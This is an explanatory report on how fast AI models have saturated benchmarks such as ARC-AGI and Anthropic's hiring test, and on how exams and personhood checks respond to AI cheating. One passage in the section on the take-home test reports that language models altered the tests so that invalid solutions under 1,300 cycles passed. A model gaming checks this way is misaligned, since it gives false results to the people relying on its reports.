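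Removing easy questions can lower scores a good deal without any change in the models. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, leaving 40. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on those, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both would also solve the 30 easy questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, so filtering widened the gap between them from 6 points to 11. Filtering makes the test better at ranking current models but adds no harder questions.

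Zellers and colleagues planned to rebuild HellaSwag in the same format once a model solved it. Their method needs a language model that makes mistakes people notice but the filter misses, so it becomes harder to use as models write better. Questions that are easy for people and hard for machines have also become scarcer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presented 544 simple questions, chosen so that a leading model's failure would be surprising. The top five models answered 96 to 98% of them correctly on a single attempt.

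Kelly and colleagues restored some difficulty by scoring the questions in families of four and requiring a model to succeed consistently across related questions and repeated attempts. The same five models then averaged 85.8%. Compounding alone would produce roughly this score, since a model that is right 96 to 98% of the time gets all four of a set of independent questions right 85 to 92% of the time. The stricter rule makes rare errors easier to see, and reliability matters to anyone who uses a model many times a day. But a model that made half as many errors would recover about half of the lost points.

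## How quickly were the three versions of ARC-AGI solved?

In 2019, François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, designed puzzles that nobody could solve by remembering other puzzles. He hoped they would stay hard for any program that relies on memory, whereas filtering a benchmark against a current model produces questions that one model gets wrong. Models took five years to score above 85% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, they took just over five months with one harness, and no model has yet reached 85% with the other.

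### Easy for people, hard for AI

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple task might pair a 3×3 grid that has some red cells with a 9×9 grid made of nine blocks. Each block whose position matches a red cell contains a copy of the small grid, and the other blocks are empty. Every task has its own rule, so answers to earlier tasks don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the newest version, reports that people need an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, which often combines several rules.

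ARC-AGI-3 instead uses games without instructions. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, so the player has to learn how to get around, how combat works and where the patrols will go next. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

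All three versions rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, for example that objects hold together when they move. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and don't use green to mean "go". ARC Prize also tested the games to check that a random player would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, the same limit that Chellapilla and colleagues wanted for CAPTCHAs.

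The claim that the tasks are "easy for humans" is weaker than it sounds. ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level. Six or more people finished many of the games, but a game could qualify even if eight of the ten failed to finish it. The human scores for ARC-AGI-1 come from just two testers, who got 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

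### The scores

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | – | – | – |
| May 2025 | o3 | – | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Best commercial model | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% | – |
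| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.43% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the scores since June 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists each OpenAI model family on one line. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the last three OpenAI rows belong to GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports o3's 3% score.

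Language models barely improved on ARC-AGI-1 for four years, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Scores then jumped suddenly with o3, OpenAI's reasoning model (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). It scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks.

ARC Prize suspects that newer models have had much more practice than that. A developer can have a model invent grid tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successes, the process that Wei's verifier's law describes. ARC Prize's evidence is a run by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC, yet in its reasoning the model used ARC's colors, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it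 doesn't show how many points that added to its score.

ARC Prize published only 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Models' scores on the semi-private half of those 110 games still rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months.

### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how few moves it needs as well as on whether it finishes. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who completed it and uses their median number of moves, *h*, as the human baseline. A model that completes the level in *a* moves scores

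(*h* / *a*)².

With a human baseline of 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that matches the human baseline but stops after three levels gets 6/15, or 40%. A model earns a little extra for beating the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

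This rule helps explain why the first scores were so low. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, in four times the baseline number of moves, would score 1/15 × (1/4)², or 0.42%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, which is consistent with finishing the tutorials but not with getting much further.

In a run with the provider adapter, Astra scored 98.6%, beating the human baseline on 96% of levels and using 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The 99.9% score came from a run with a slightly lower reasoning setting. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human.

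The human baseline, set at 100%, leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so it describes a typical successful player. The average tester can therefore score as little as 48%, by OpenAI's estimate.

### Which harness counts?

The standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning between turns and eventually dropped its oldest moves. But it carried the model's entire reply over to the next turn, so the model could leave itself notes.

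In 2026, people disputed how much the losses mattered. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) described ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by those two models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the errors the study found explained why both models scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI blamed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion on the harness. Two settings, which retained Sol's reasoning and summarized its old moves, tripled its score on the public games and cut the text it generated to about a sixth.

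Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder, he considers a setting fair if it wasn't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and any user of the company's API can turn it on. He conceded that companies would then compete under different settings but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

That changed ARC Prize's launch policy of using no special harness for official scores. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses for a few public games and then tried them on the rest. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. A harness like this can contain its designers' ideas about how to win particular games. Chollet's rule fits the purpose of the test reasonably well, because a setting that preserves a model's own reasoning adds no such ideas.

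It is less clear which of the two settings raised the score. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the provider adapter, 34 points more than its best score with the standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. At that setting there was presumably no private reasoning to keep, so the summaries, or some other difference between the harnesses, may explain most of that gap. Oddly, with the standard harness Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% with low reasoning. Perhaps without private reasoning it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, and so had better notes on the next turn.

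The Next Web also admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses were different. It is easy to make the same mistake with ARC Prize's list of results, which shows the adapter score wherever there is one. With the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 7.8% in early July to 30.2% later that month and 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current best as 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. That is still a very fast rise, but the score remains below parity.

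The standard harness is also better for comparing models. With provider adapters, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra all score between 97% and 100%, so the test is saturated. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points.

### How long each version lasted

| Version | Published | Time to first break | Time until a model passed 85% | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
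| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about a year | 5 years 1 month | at most 6 years 7 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | at most 7½ months | at most 14½ months | not reached |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | March 2026 | 3½ months | just over 5 months | just over 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 3½ months | over 8 months, not reached | over 8 months, not reached |

ARC Prize's launch reports give the scores machines had reached but no upper limit, so the table counts the first clear rise above the early scores as the first break. For ARC-AGI-3, that is Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness, which both rows use. The 85% column uses the target ARC Prize set for its contests on the two grid versions.

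When ARC-AGI-1 was first broken depends on what kind of program counts. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. ARC-AGI-1 resisted language models until late 2024. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, a specialised program from the research group Tufa Labs scored 12.58% on three hidden games in an August 2025 preview contest, mostly by exploring moves in search of a solution.

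The dates when models matched humans depend just as much on which human score is used. The testers as a group could solve all of ARC-AGI-2, and the best model still scores 95.8%. A typical person working alone would score lower than the group, and models may have passed that person's score some time ago.

On ARC-AGI-3, AI matched the typical successful player in September 2026 with one harness but has not yet done so with the other. Astra passed the average tester's score of 48% that month with both harnesses. OpenAI appears to have estimated the 48% from the public games, while Astra's 62.7% comes from harder ones, so this comparison probably understates Astra's lead.

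Later versions of ARC-AGI were solved faster as the effort to solve them grew. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, while the 2026 contests offered $2 million and, by Faisal's count, drew 8,466 teams. People also attempted the later versions with models that could already reason, so the solving times alone don't measure how hard the puzzles were.

### What it costs, and what small systems can do

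Astra scored 99.9% on 55 games at a cost of $18,817, or about $342 a game. The best run with the standard harness cost $26,098 and scored 37 points lower. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize's annual contests are for much cheaper systems. The rules bar internet access during the evaluation, which excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude, and winners must publish their code. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget for contest systems of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. In 2025, the winner solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private tasks at 20 cents a task.

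ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that three other teams also passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's prize the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Commercial models had passed 85% by June, and offline systems did so before entries closed on 2 November. ARC-AGI-2 therefore had both an expensive solution and a cheap one within about a year of the best commercial model scoring 37.6%.

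Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The winning score can't be compared directly with the commercial models' scores, because contest teams build their own harnesses and play a separate set of private games. According to ARC Prize, the system Tufa Labs entered at an earlier stage, in June, ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and played by writing and running short programs. Tufa Labs found that its hand-crafted tools made the model play worse.

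Some much smaller systems also solve a fair number of the grid tasks. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program searches for the shortest rule that explains the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. Public tasks are a weaker test than private ones because designers can look at them while building their systems.

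ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. The earlier versions had answers or goals that a computer could check and that untrained people could reach in minutes. If ARC-AGI-4 is to keep both features, ARC Prize will need to find tasks whose solutions untrained people can invent quickly and a computer can grade.

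## Can exams and hiring tests be kept resistant to AI?

Exams and hiring tests are meant to compare people, so they stop working once a candidate can hand in a model's answers. Examiners can redesign the questions so that models get them wrong, or supervise candidates so that they can't use a model. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the first version of one hiring test stayed resistant to AI for about fifteen months, and the redesigned version for only several months. Supervision in a test centre has held up better, but candidates have to travel there, and it doesn't suit work that takes days or weeks.

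### Anthropic's take-home test

In late 2023, Anthropic needed engineers who could make programs run faster on AI chips, and more people applied than its staff could interview. Tristan Hume, one of its engineers, spent two weeks designing a take-home test for applicants. In January 2026, he described in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how successive Claude models had beaten it.

Applicants had four hours to speed up slow but working code for an imaginary chip, which Hume had simulated in software. The score was the number of clock cycles the code took to run, so lower was better. The chip could do several things in each cycle, and much of the skill was in arranging the work so that no part of the chip sat idle. Hume let applicants use AI, as they would on the job. About 1,000 people took the test from early 2024 on, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering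 team.

By May 2025, over half of the applicants would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then did better than almost all the applicants within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test there. The second version also added features to the chip, so that there was more to discover, and cut the time limit to two hours because four-hour tests were hard to schedule.

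A few months later, a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped because it had wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out further gains. After Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found the trick. By the end of two hours, it had matched the best score a person had achieved within the time limit, and that person had used Claude 4 heavily. The hint makes this session doubtful evidence of parity with people, but Opus 4.5 also beat people in more rigorous two-hour runs.

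Hume based his first attempt at a replacement on a difficult problem from work. The task was to rearrange a table of data without making several reads wait for the same part of the chip's memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the rearrangement by reorganising the whole calculation, which Hume had not thought of. When Hume changed the problem to rule that out, the model got stuck at first but found the best solution when given longer to think. Engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of chip, so Hume suspects that the model had seen plenty of relevant material in training.

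For the next test, Hume looked for problems that models would rarely have seen. The test borrows from the programming games of the studio Zachtronics. In one of them, each chip holds only about ten instructions and stores one or two numbers. Applicants solve puzzles with a tiny, awkward set of instructions, aiming for the shortest program. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle that Hume tried on it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still beat the model on the others.

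This version no longer resembles the job. Hume regrets that, but writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The loss is serious because a hiring test is only useful if it predicts how people will work. Hume says early scores do match the quality of applicants' past work, but gives no figures.

Hume also chose the puzzles partly because the current model failed them, so the next model may do much better, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Unfamiliarity is a better reason to expect resistance than one model's failure, but the private games of ARC-AGI-3 were unfamiliar too and did not stay resistant for long. Anthropic released only the original test, so outsiders can't check how newer models do on the puzzles.

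### What later models did with the original

Anthropic says that when the test was released, the best human solution produced without a time limit was substantially faster than any of Claude's, but it has not disclosed how fast that solution was. Others have since run newer models on the released test. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, a blog post from March 2026, reports a run by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which explains a public leaderboard, lists runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) contains the best-documented human entry without a time limit.

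| Who or what | Working time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code of the two-hour version | – | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours | 2,164 |
| Best human within the time limit | 2 hours | about 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 2 hours | 1,523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | many hours | 1,363 |
| A human entrant, February 2026 | no limit | 1,218 |
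| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

Fable 5's solution took 999 cycles, 27% fewer than Opus 4.5's best, and Fable 5 found it in far less time. Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs that others may not be able to repeat. It also isn't clear that 999 cycles beats the best human result. In February 2026 a programmer had already explained how to get below 1,000 in a post titled *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*. Fable 5 came out months later and may have learned from posts like that one.

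The test also shows why people need to check scores even when a computer can check them. In the test's notes, Anthropic (2026) warns that none of the first-day solutions under 1,300 cycles were valid, because in each case a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier.

Other employers have the same difficulty. In *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, an engineer at the AI company Elicit describes writing a new take-home test that Opus 4.5 solved more or less on its first attempt. Elicit calls this "the treadmill problem".

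### Exams that nobody watches

Hume also wrote a question for live interviews in 2023, and by the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a model could answer all of it. Anthropic can still use the question, and does, because it bars AI from live interviews unless the interviewer allows it (Fortune, 2025), and because an interviewer can see and question the applicant, which isn't possible during a take-home exam.

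Even GPT-4 could pass take-home university exams unnoticed. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues invented 33 students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to five psychology exams. The exams required either four short answers or a 1,500-word essay. The markers, who also had 1,134 real submissions to grade, did not know about the experiment. The researchers hardly edited the text, yet 94% of the AI scripts went undetected. On average, the AI scripts scored about half a grade boundary higher than the real ones. Some of the real students may have used AI too, in which case GPT-4's advantage over unaided students was probably larger.

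Software that detects AI-written text has improved since then, but not enough to settle individual cases. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. In 2026, Van Vlasselaer and colleagues tried four detectors on 160 papers, 40 of them written by people alone. False alarms were rare, and one detector also did well on AI text that software had disguised. But with only 40 human papers, even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 80 of Reading's 1,134 real submissions. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues advise against using detectors as the only evidence in serious cases.

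Topaz and Bahl looked at exam scores instead of text. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave 86 students a midterm to take at home without books or notes, and trusted them to follow the rules. They averaged 96 out of 100, whereas earlier classes had averaged between 65 and 80 on midterms that Serrano considers easier. After Serrano announced that the final would take place in a supervised room, 18 students dropped the course and 9 more skipped the final. Among the 59 who took both exams, the average score fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final.

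Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Others suggested that scores fell because of exam nerves, a harder final, or the fact that students who score close to 100 are likely to score lower next time. Topaz and Bahl reasoned that under any of these explanations, students who did better on the midterm should still have tended to do better on the final. They measured the correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if one score predicts the other perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Their models of the innocent explanations gave correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but the real correlation was 0.06. They then randomly shuffled the final scores among the students many times. The real correlation was not detectably different from the shuffled ones, although the test had a more than 90% chance of detecting a link of the expected strength.

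This does not prove that the students cheated. A final that tested quite different skills could also explain the lack of a detectable correlation, and the scores can't show which students used AI, if any did. But unsupervised exams used to be a better measure of what students knew. Topaz and Bahl cite a study by Chan and Ahn (2023) of about 2,000 students in 18 courses, who sat unsupervised online exams before modern AI assistants were widely available. Their scores had a correlation of 0.59 with their results under supervision. Students certainly cheated in those exams, but the scores still partly reflected who knew the material. Topaz and Bahl could not detect any such relationship in Serrano's midterm scores.

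*Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025), a pilot study of a programming class of 120, found that more than 25% of those who answered an anonymous survey admitted to AI plagiarism. Only one student agreed to an interview. One class can't show how common AI cheating is, and surveys give only a rough idea. Some universities are changing their exams without waiting for better figures. At Princeton, the number of scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later, according to Topaz and Bahl.

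### Watching candidates through a webcam

Remote proctoring is meant to give an exam taken at home the same protection as one in an exam hall. Candidates typically prove who they are, show the room to a webcam and share their screen. A person watches live, or software flags unusual movements and sounds for someone to review later. The software may also stop candidates from opening other programs.

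Webcam proctoring seems to have deterred some cheating before modern AI. Topaz and Bahl describe a 2020 study by Dendir and Maxwell of 648 students in two online courses. Average exam scores were lower after the courses introduced webcam proctoring than in earlier terms, by 18.6 percentage points in economics and 13.5 points in geography. Dendir and Maxwell attribute the drop mainly to less cheating, though the stress of being on camera may also have lowered scores.

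A webcam covers only part of a room, and a candidate can look normal on camera while getting help. Ms. JD's *No Room for Flexibility* quotes Steve Addicott of the test-security firm Caveon, who says that cheating rings sometimes gain remote access to a candidate's computer and answer the questions themselves. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) finds that most research on online cheating concerns physical behaviour, and that very few studies try to detect AI use from how candidates work through the questions.

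Two large examining bodies have largely stopped offering remote exams after about six years. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body, stopped selling most remote exams in November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams into test centres from March 2026, with an exception for countries that have no centre. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites only concern about security "as technology evolves". Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, believes online safeguards can't keep up with modern cheating, particularly when it involves AI.

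The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, went remote in May 2020 and returned to test centres in August 2026. The organisation that runs it has not named AI as the reason. In 2025 it suspended online testing in mainland China because of organised businesses that claimed to offer cheating services for virtually every standardised test. Susan Krinsky describes these businesses as increasingly aggressive in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*. As with CAPTCHAs, paid human helpers had got around the test's security without AI. AI makes the problem worse mainly by making cheating cheaper, since a candidate no longer has to find and pay somebody who knows the subject.

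Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* announced the general return to test centres. At the time, about 40% of candidates were testing remotely, but they accounted for most of the scores that the organisers held back for checks. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely to have a score held as someone in a centre. Remote candidates may have cheated more often, or webcams may produce more footage that looks suspicious.

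### AI inside the exam room

Krinsky also concedes that test centres are "not a panacea". A supervisor in the room can see the whole candidate and the desk, but devices are getting smaller. In June 2026 police arrested someone over an attempt to cheat in a university entrance exam in Istanbul, involving an app that solved exam questions from photos, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Cheating Attempt in Istanbul University Entrance Exam Leads to Arrest* (2026). In South Korea, examiners have caught candidates wearing AI glasses, which have a camera in the frame, in language and professional qualification tests. The rules for the country's 2027 university entrance exam explicitly ban smart glasses.

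Two proposals from November 2026 go further than a ban. *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (2026) proposes that candidates wear special glasses that the examiners hand out and collect. The question paper would look blurred without them. Wearing the glasses would leave candidates no obvious place to put a camera that records what they see. Candidates who need spectacles would get prescription inserts. *SEOYUN* (2026) proposes changing the printed paper so that an AI system reading a photo of it refuses to answer or becomes less useful.

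Compulsory glasses would keep AI out physically, so they shouldn't become weaker as models improve. A test sheet that makes AI refuse to answer is more like a CAPTCHA, because it depends on how current models react to an image, and the next model may react differently. *SEOYUN* leaves tests with real glasses and human readers to a later stage. Both papers also point out that the Korean news reports don't measure how often people cheat with AI glasses or how often it works. The reports cover only people whom examiners caught.

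China restricts AI services during exams as well as controlling the exam room. More than 13 million people a year take its university entrance exam, the gaokao, within the same few days in June. Exam centres ban phones and jam radio signals. During exam hours in June 2025, the makers of the country's most popular chatbots also restricted photo recognition, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that the companies planned to repeat the restrictions in 2026.

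City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that during the 2025 gaokao, ByteDance's Doubao still identified landscape photos but rejected exam questions, while Moonshot's Kimi refused every image. Doubao's rule works only if the app can recognise an exam question. Refusing every image avoids that problem, but it affects everyone who wants help with a picture. Mothership reports that the restrictions also affected some university students who weren't taking the gaokao.

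Shutting down AI services during an exam only works if the whole country sits the exam at once and nearly all the popular services take part. The LSAT runs eight times a year, and candidates choose their own time slots, so a similar shutdown would interrupt AI services for days at a time. Companies also can't switch off a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer. For the gaokao, the shutdown is at best a backup to the searches and signal jammers.

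### What test centres cost

The LSAT's move to in-person testing required many more seats in test centres. In August 2025, 26,559 people took the test, 39% of them remotely, which leaves about 16,200 in test centres. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports a goal of more than 32,000 seats for August 2026, roughly twice as many. The registration fee rose by only $5, to $253, so the added burden on candidates is mostly travel and time.

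Those burdens are heavier for some candidates than others. When ACCA announced its withdrawal of remote exams, students complained that there was one centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon and Cornwall, according to PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. The LSAT still allows remote testing for people who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre, according to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. Under that rule, the ACCA student, who lives about 140 miles away, would qualify only if the journey took more than three hours each way. Ms. JD argues that remote testing let some rural and overseas candidates take the LSAT when they would otherwise have had to put off their application for a year.

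Disabled candidates may also be unable to use a test centre. LSAT candidates can test remotely if a centre can't provide what they medically need. ACCA's policy is to make adjustments inside the centres.

Every exception to in-person testing gives cheats a way in, and they have the most reason to ask for one. But remote candidates are easier to supervise when there are few of them. The LSAT assigns a live human proctor to all of its remote candidates, and ACCA argues that its checks will work better with fewer remote exams to cover. Long journeys would be far too much to ask for weekly coursework, but an occasional one seems reasonable for a qualification that people take a few times in their lives and that law schools and employers then rely on for years, provided that people who truly can't travel have an alternative.

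### Oral exams

An examiner can let students do the coursework at home and then question them about it in person. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) calls the in-person oral exam one of the few formats that a language model can't complete for a student. Only the conversation needs supervision, and it may take just 15 minutes for coursework that took weeks.

Oral exams are rare because they use so much of the examiners' time. One instructor spent twenty hours examining forty students, or half an hour on each. At that rate, a class of 250 would take 125 hours.

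Several universities have therefore tried AI examiners. At New York University, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) used a voice AI to examine 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 the following spring (*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*). Three language models graded each transcript separately, then read one another's grades and revised their own. Grading cost less than a dollar per exam. The exams in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* took place in writing, lasted twenty minutes and cost about 25 cents each.

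*Explain Your Code* (2026), the largest of these trials, also tested whether the exam measures anything. Each 16-minute exam had three typed questions about particular lines of the student's own program, which became harder or easier depending on the answers. The 247 students in an operating systems course took 546 of these exams, about 146 hours of questioning in total.

How well students explained their programs had no clear relation to how good the programs were (correlation −0.07, margin of error −0.21 to 0.06). Explanation scores did track students' average grades across their degrees, with a correlation of 0.42. Nearly all the programs passed the automatic tests. These results are what one would expect if AI had written much of the code, because the code would then be weak evidence of the student's own ability. But code quality also can't separate students if nearly all of them submit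 good code, whether or not AI wrote it. And average grades partly reflect how well people handle exams in general, so the 0.42 correlation may partly reflect exam skill as well as an understanding of the code.

Students who take a typed exam alone could have a second model answer the AI examiner's questions. An oral exam over a video call is not much safer. Elicit has already had job applicants who used AI to answer screening questions in real time, and some who altered their appearance with AI filters. An AI examiner saves a person the time of asking the questions, but somebody still has to make sure that the student is the one answering.

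### Letting candidates use AI

If people will use AI at work, an exam that bans it may measure the wrong skills. Topaz and Bahl cite Eaton (2023), who expects writing with AI to become normal and thinks it pointless to try to separate the person's writing from the AI's. Hume refused to ban AI from Anthropic's test for a similar reason, and because a ban would be hard to enforce.

An exam that allows AI has to measure what a person adds to the AI's work. Suppose a model scores 80 by itself and candidates who use it score between 80 and 95. The exam can still rank the candidates. If the next model scores 95 by itself, anyone can get 95 by letting it do the work, and the exam can no longer rank them. This happened to the second version of Anthropic's hiring test, on which Opus 4.5 alone matched the best score anyone had achieved with Claude 4.

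Some of Hume's colleagues suggested passing only applicants who did much better than Claude did on its own. Hume doubted that this would work in a two-hour test. Applicants usually spend about half of that time reading the problem. By then the model is far ahead, and the best tactic may be to watch it work. A longer test would give people more chance to contribute, and in January 2026 people still outperformed the model when they had unlimited time. But few good engineers would spend several unpaid days on a job application, and even the four-hour test had delayed hiring by weeks.

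More time also gives an applicant with little skill more chances to rely on the model. Anthropic invited anyone whose solution to the released test ran in fewer than 1,487 cycles to apply. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* is by someone who at first didn't know what the words in the task meant, but reasoned that a chatbot could help since language models could evidently solve it. An applicant who met the threshold this way would show persistence and some talent for directing a model, which an employer might well value, but might not understand chips.

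Whether an exam should allow AI therefore depends on what it is meant to measure. A client may want an accountant who can spot a wrong figure without asking a model, and an exam can only test that by keeping AI out. An employer whose engineers work with AI all day learns less from such an exam. Hume says that Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, system design and working out how to check that systems are correct. These skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

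Elicit looks for the ability to review AI-written code, and finds it obvious when an applicant lacks this skill. A review exercise is short and resembles the real job. But if applicants are allowed to use AI for the review too, the exercise can distinguish stronger applicants from weaker ones only as long as the code contains mistakes that a good engineer catches and the applicant's model misses.

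## Can people prove they are human without a test that AI fails?

Unlike an examiner in the same room, a website can't see who is answering. Several projects therefore let people prove once that they are human and reuse the proof on many sites. So far, the best-documented failures of these proof-of-personhood schemes have come from people, not AI. One scheme, Idena, gave up its original rules after 33 months, when a small number of operators were paying members to pass its checks and then running their accounts.

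A proof of personhood has to show that an account belongs to a human and that the same human doesn't already have another one. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. If 1,000 people vote in an online poll and one of them has 600 extra accounts, that person can swing almost any result, even though a human controls every account.

A CAPTCHA shows that a user is human only while programs can't solve it, and it never shows that each user is a different person. Even if Slashdot had put a perfect CAPTCHA on its 1999 poll, students could still have voted hundreds of times by hand.

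| Scheme | Started | Reported size | How AI can weaken it | How people can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idena: puzzles that everyone solves at once | August 2019 | 15,778 accounts at its peak in April 2022 | Models solve most of the puzzles | Operators pay members and run their accounts |
| BrightID: vouching | 2018 | – | Generated faces, if members meet online | One person joins through separate groups of friends |
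| Proof of Humanity: videos | 2021 | – | Generated videos | One person controls other people's profiles |
| World: iris scans | July 2023 | 17.9 million sign-ups by April 2026 | Generated faces, at its selfie level | People sell their credentials |
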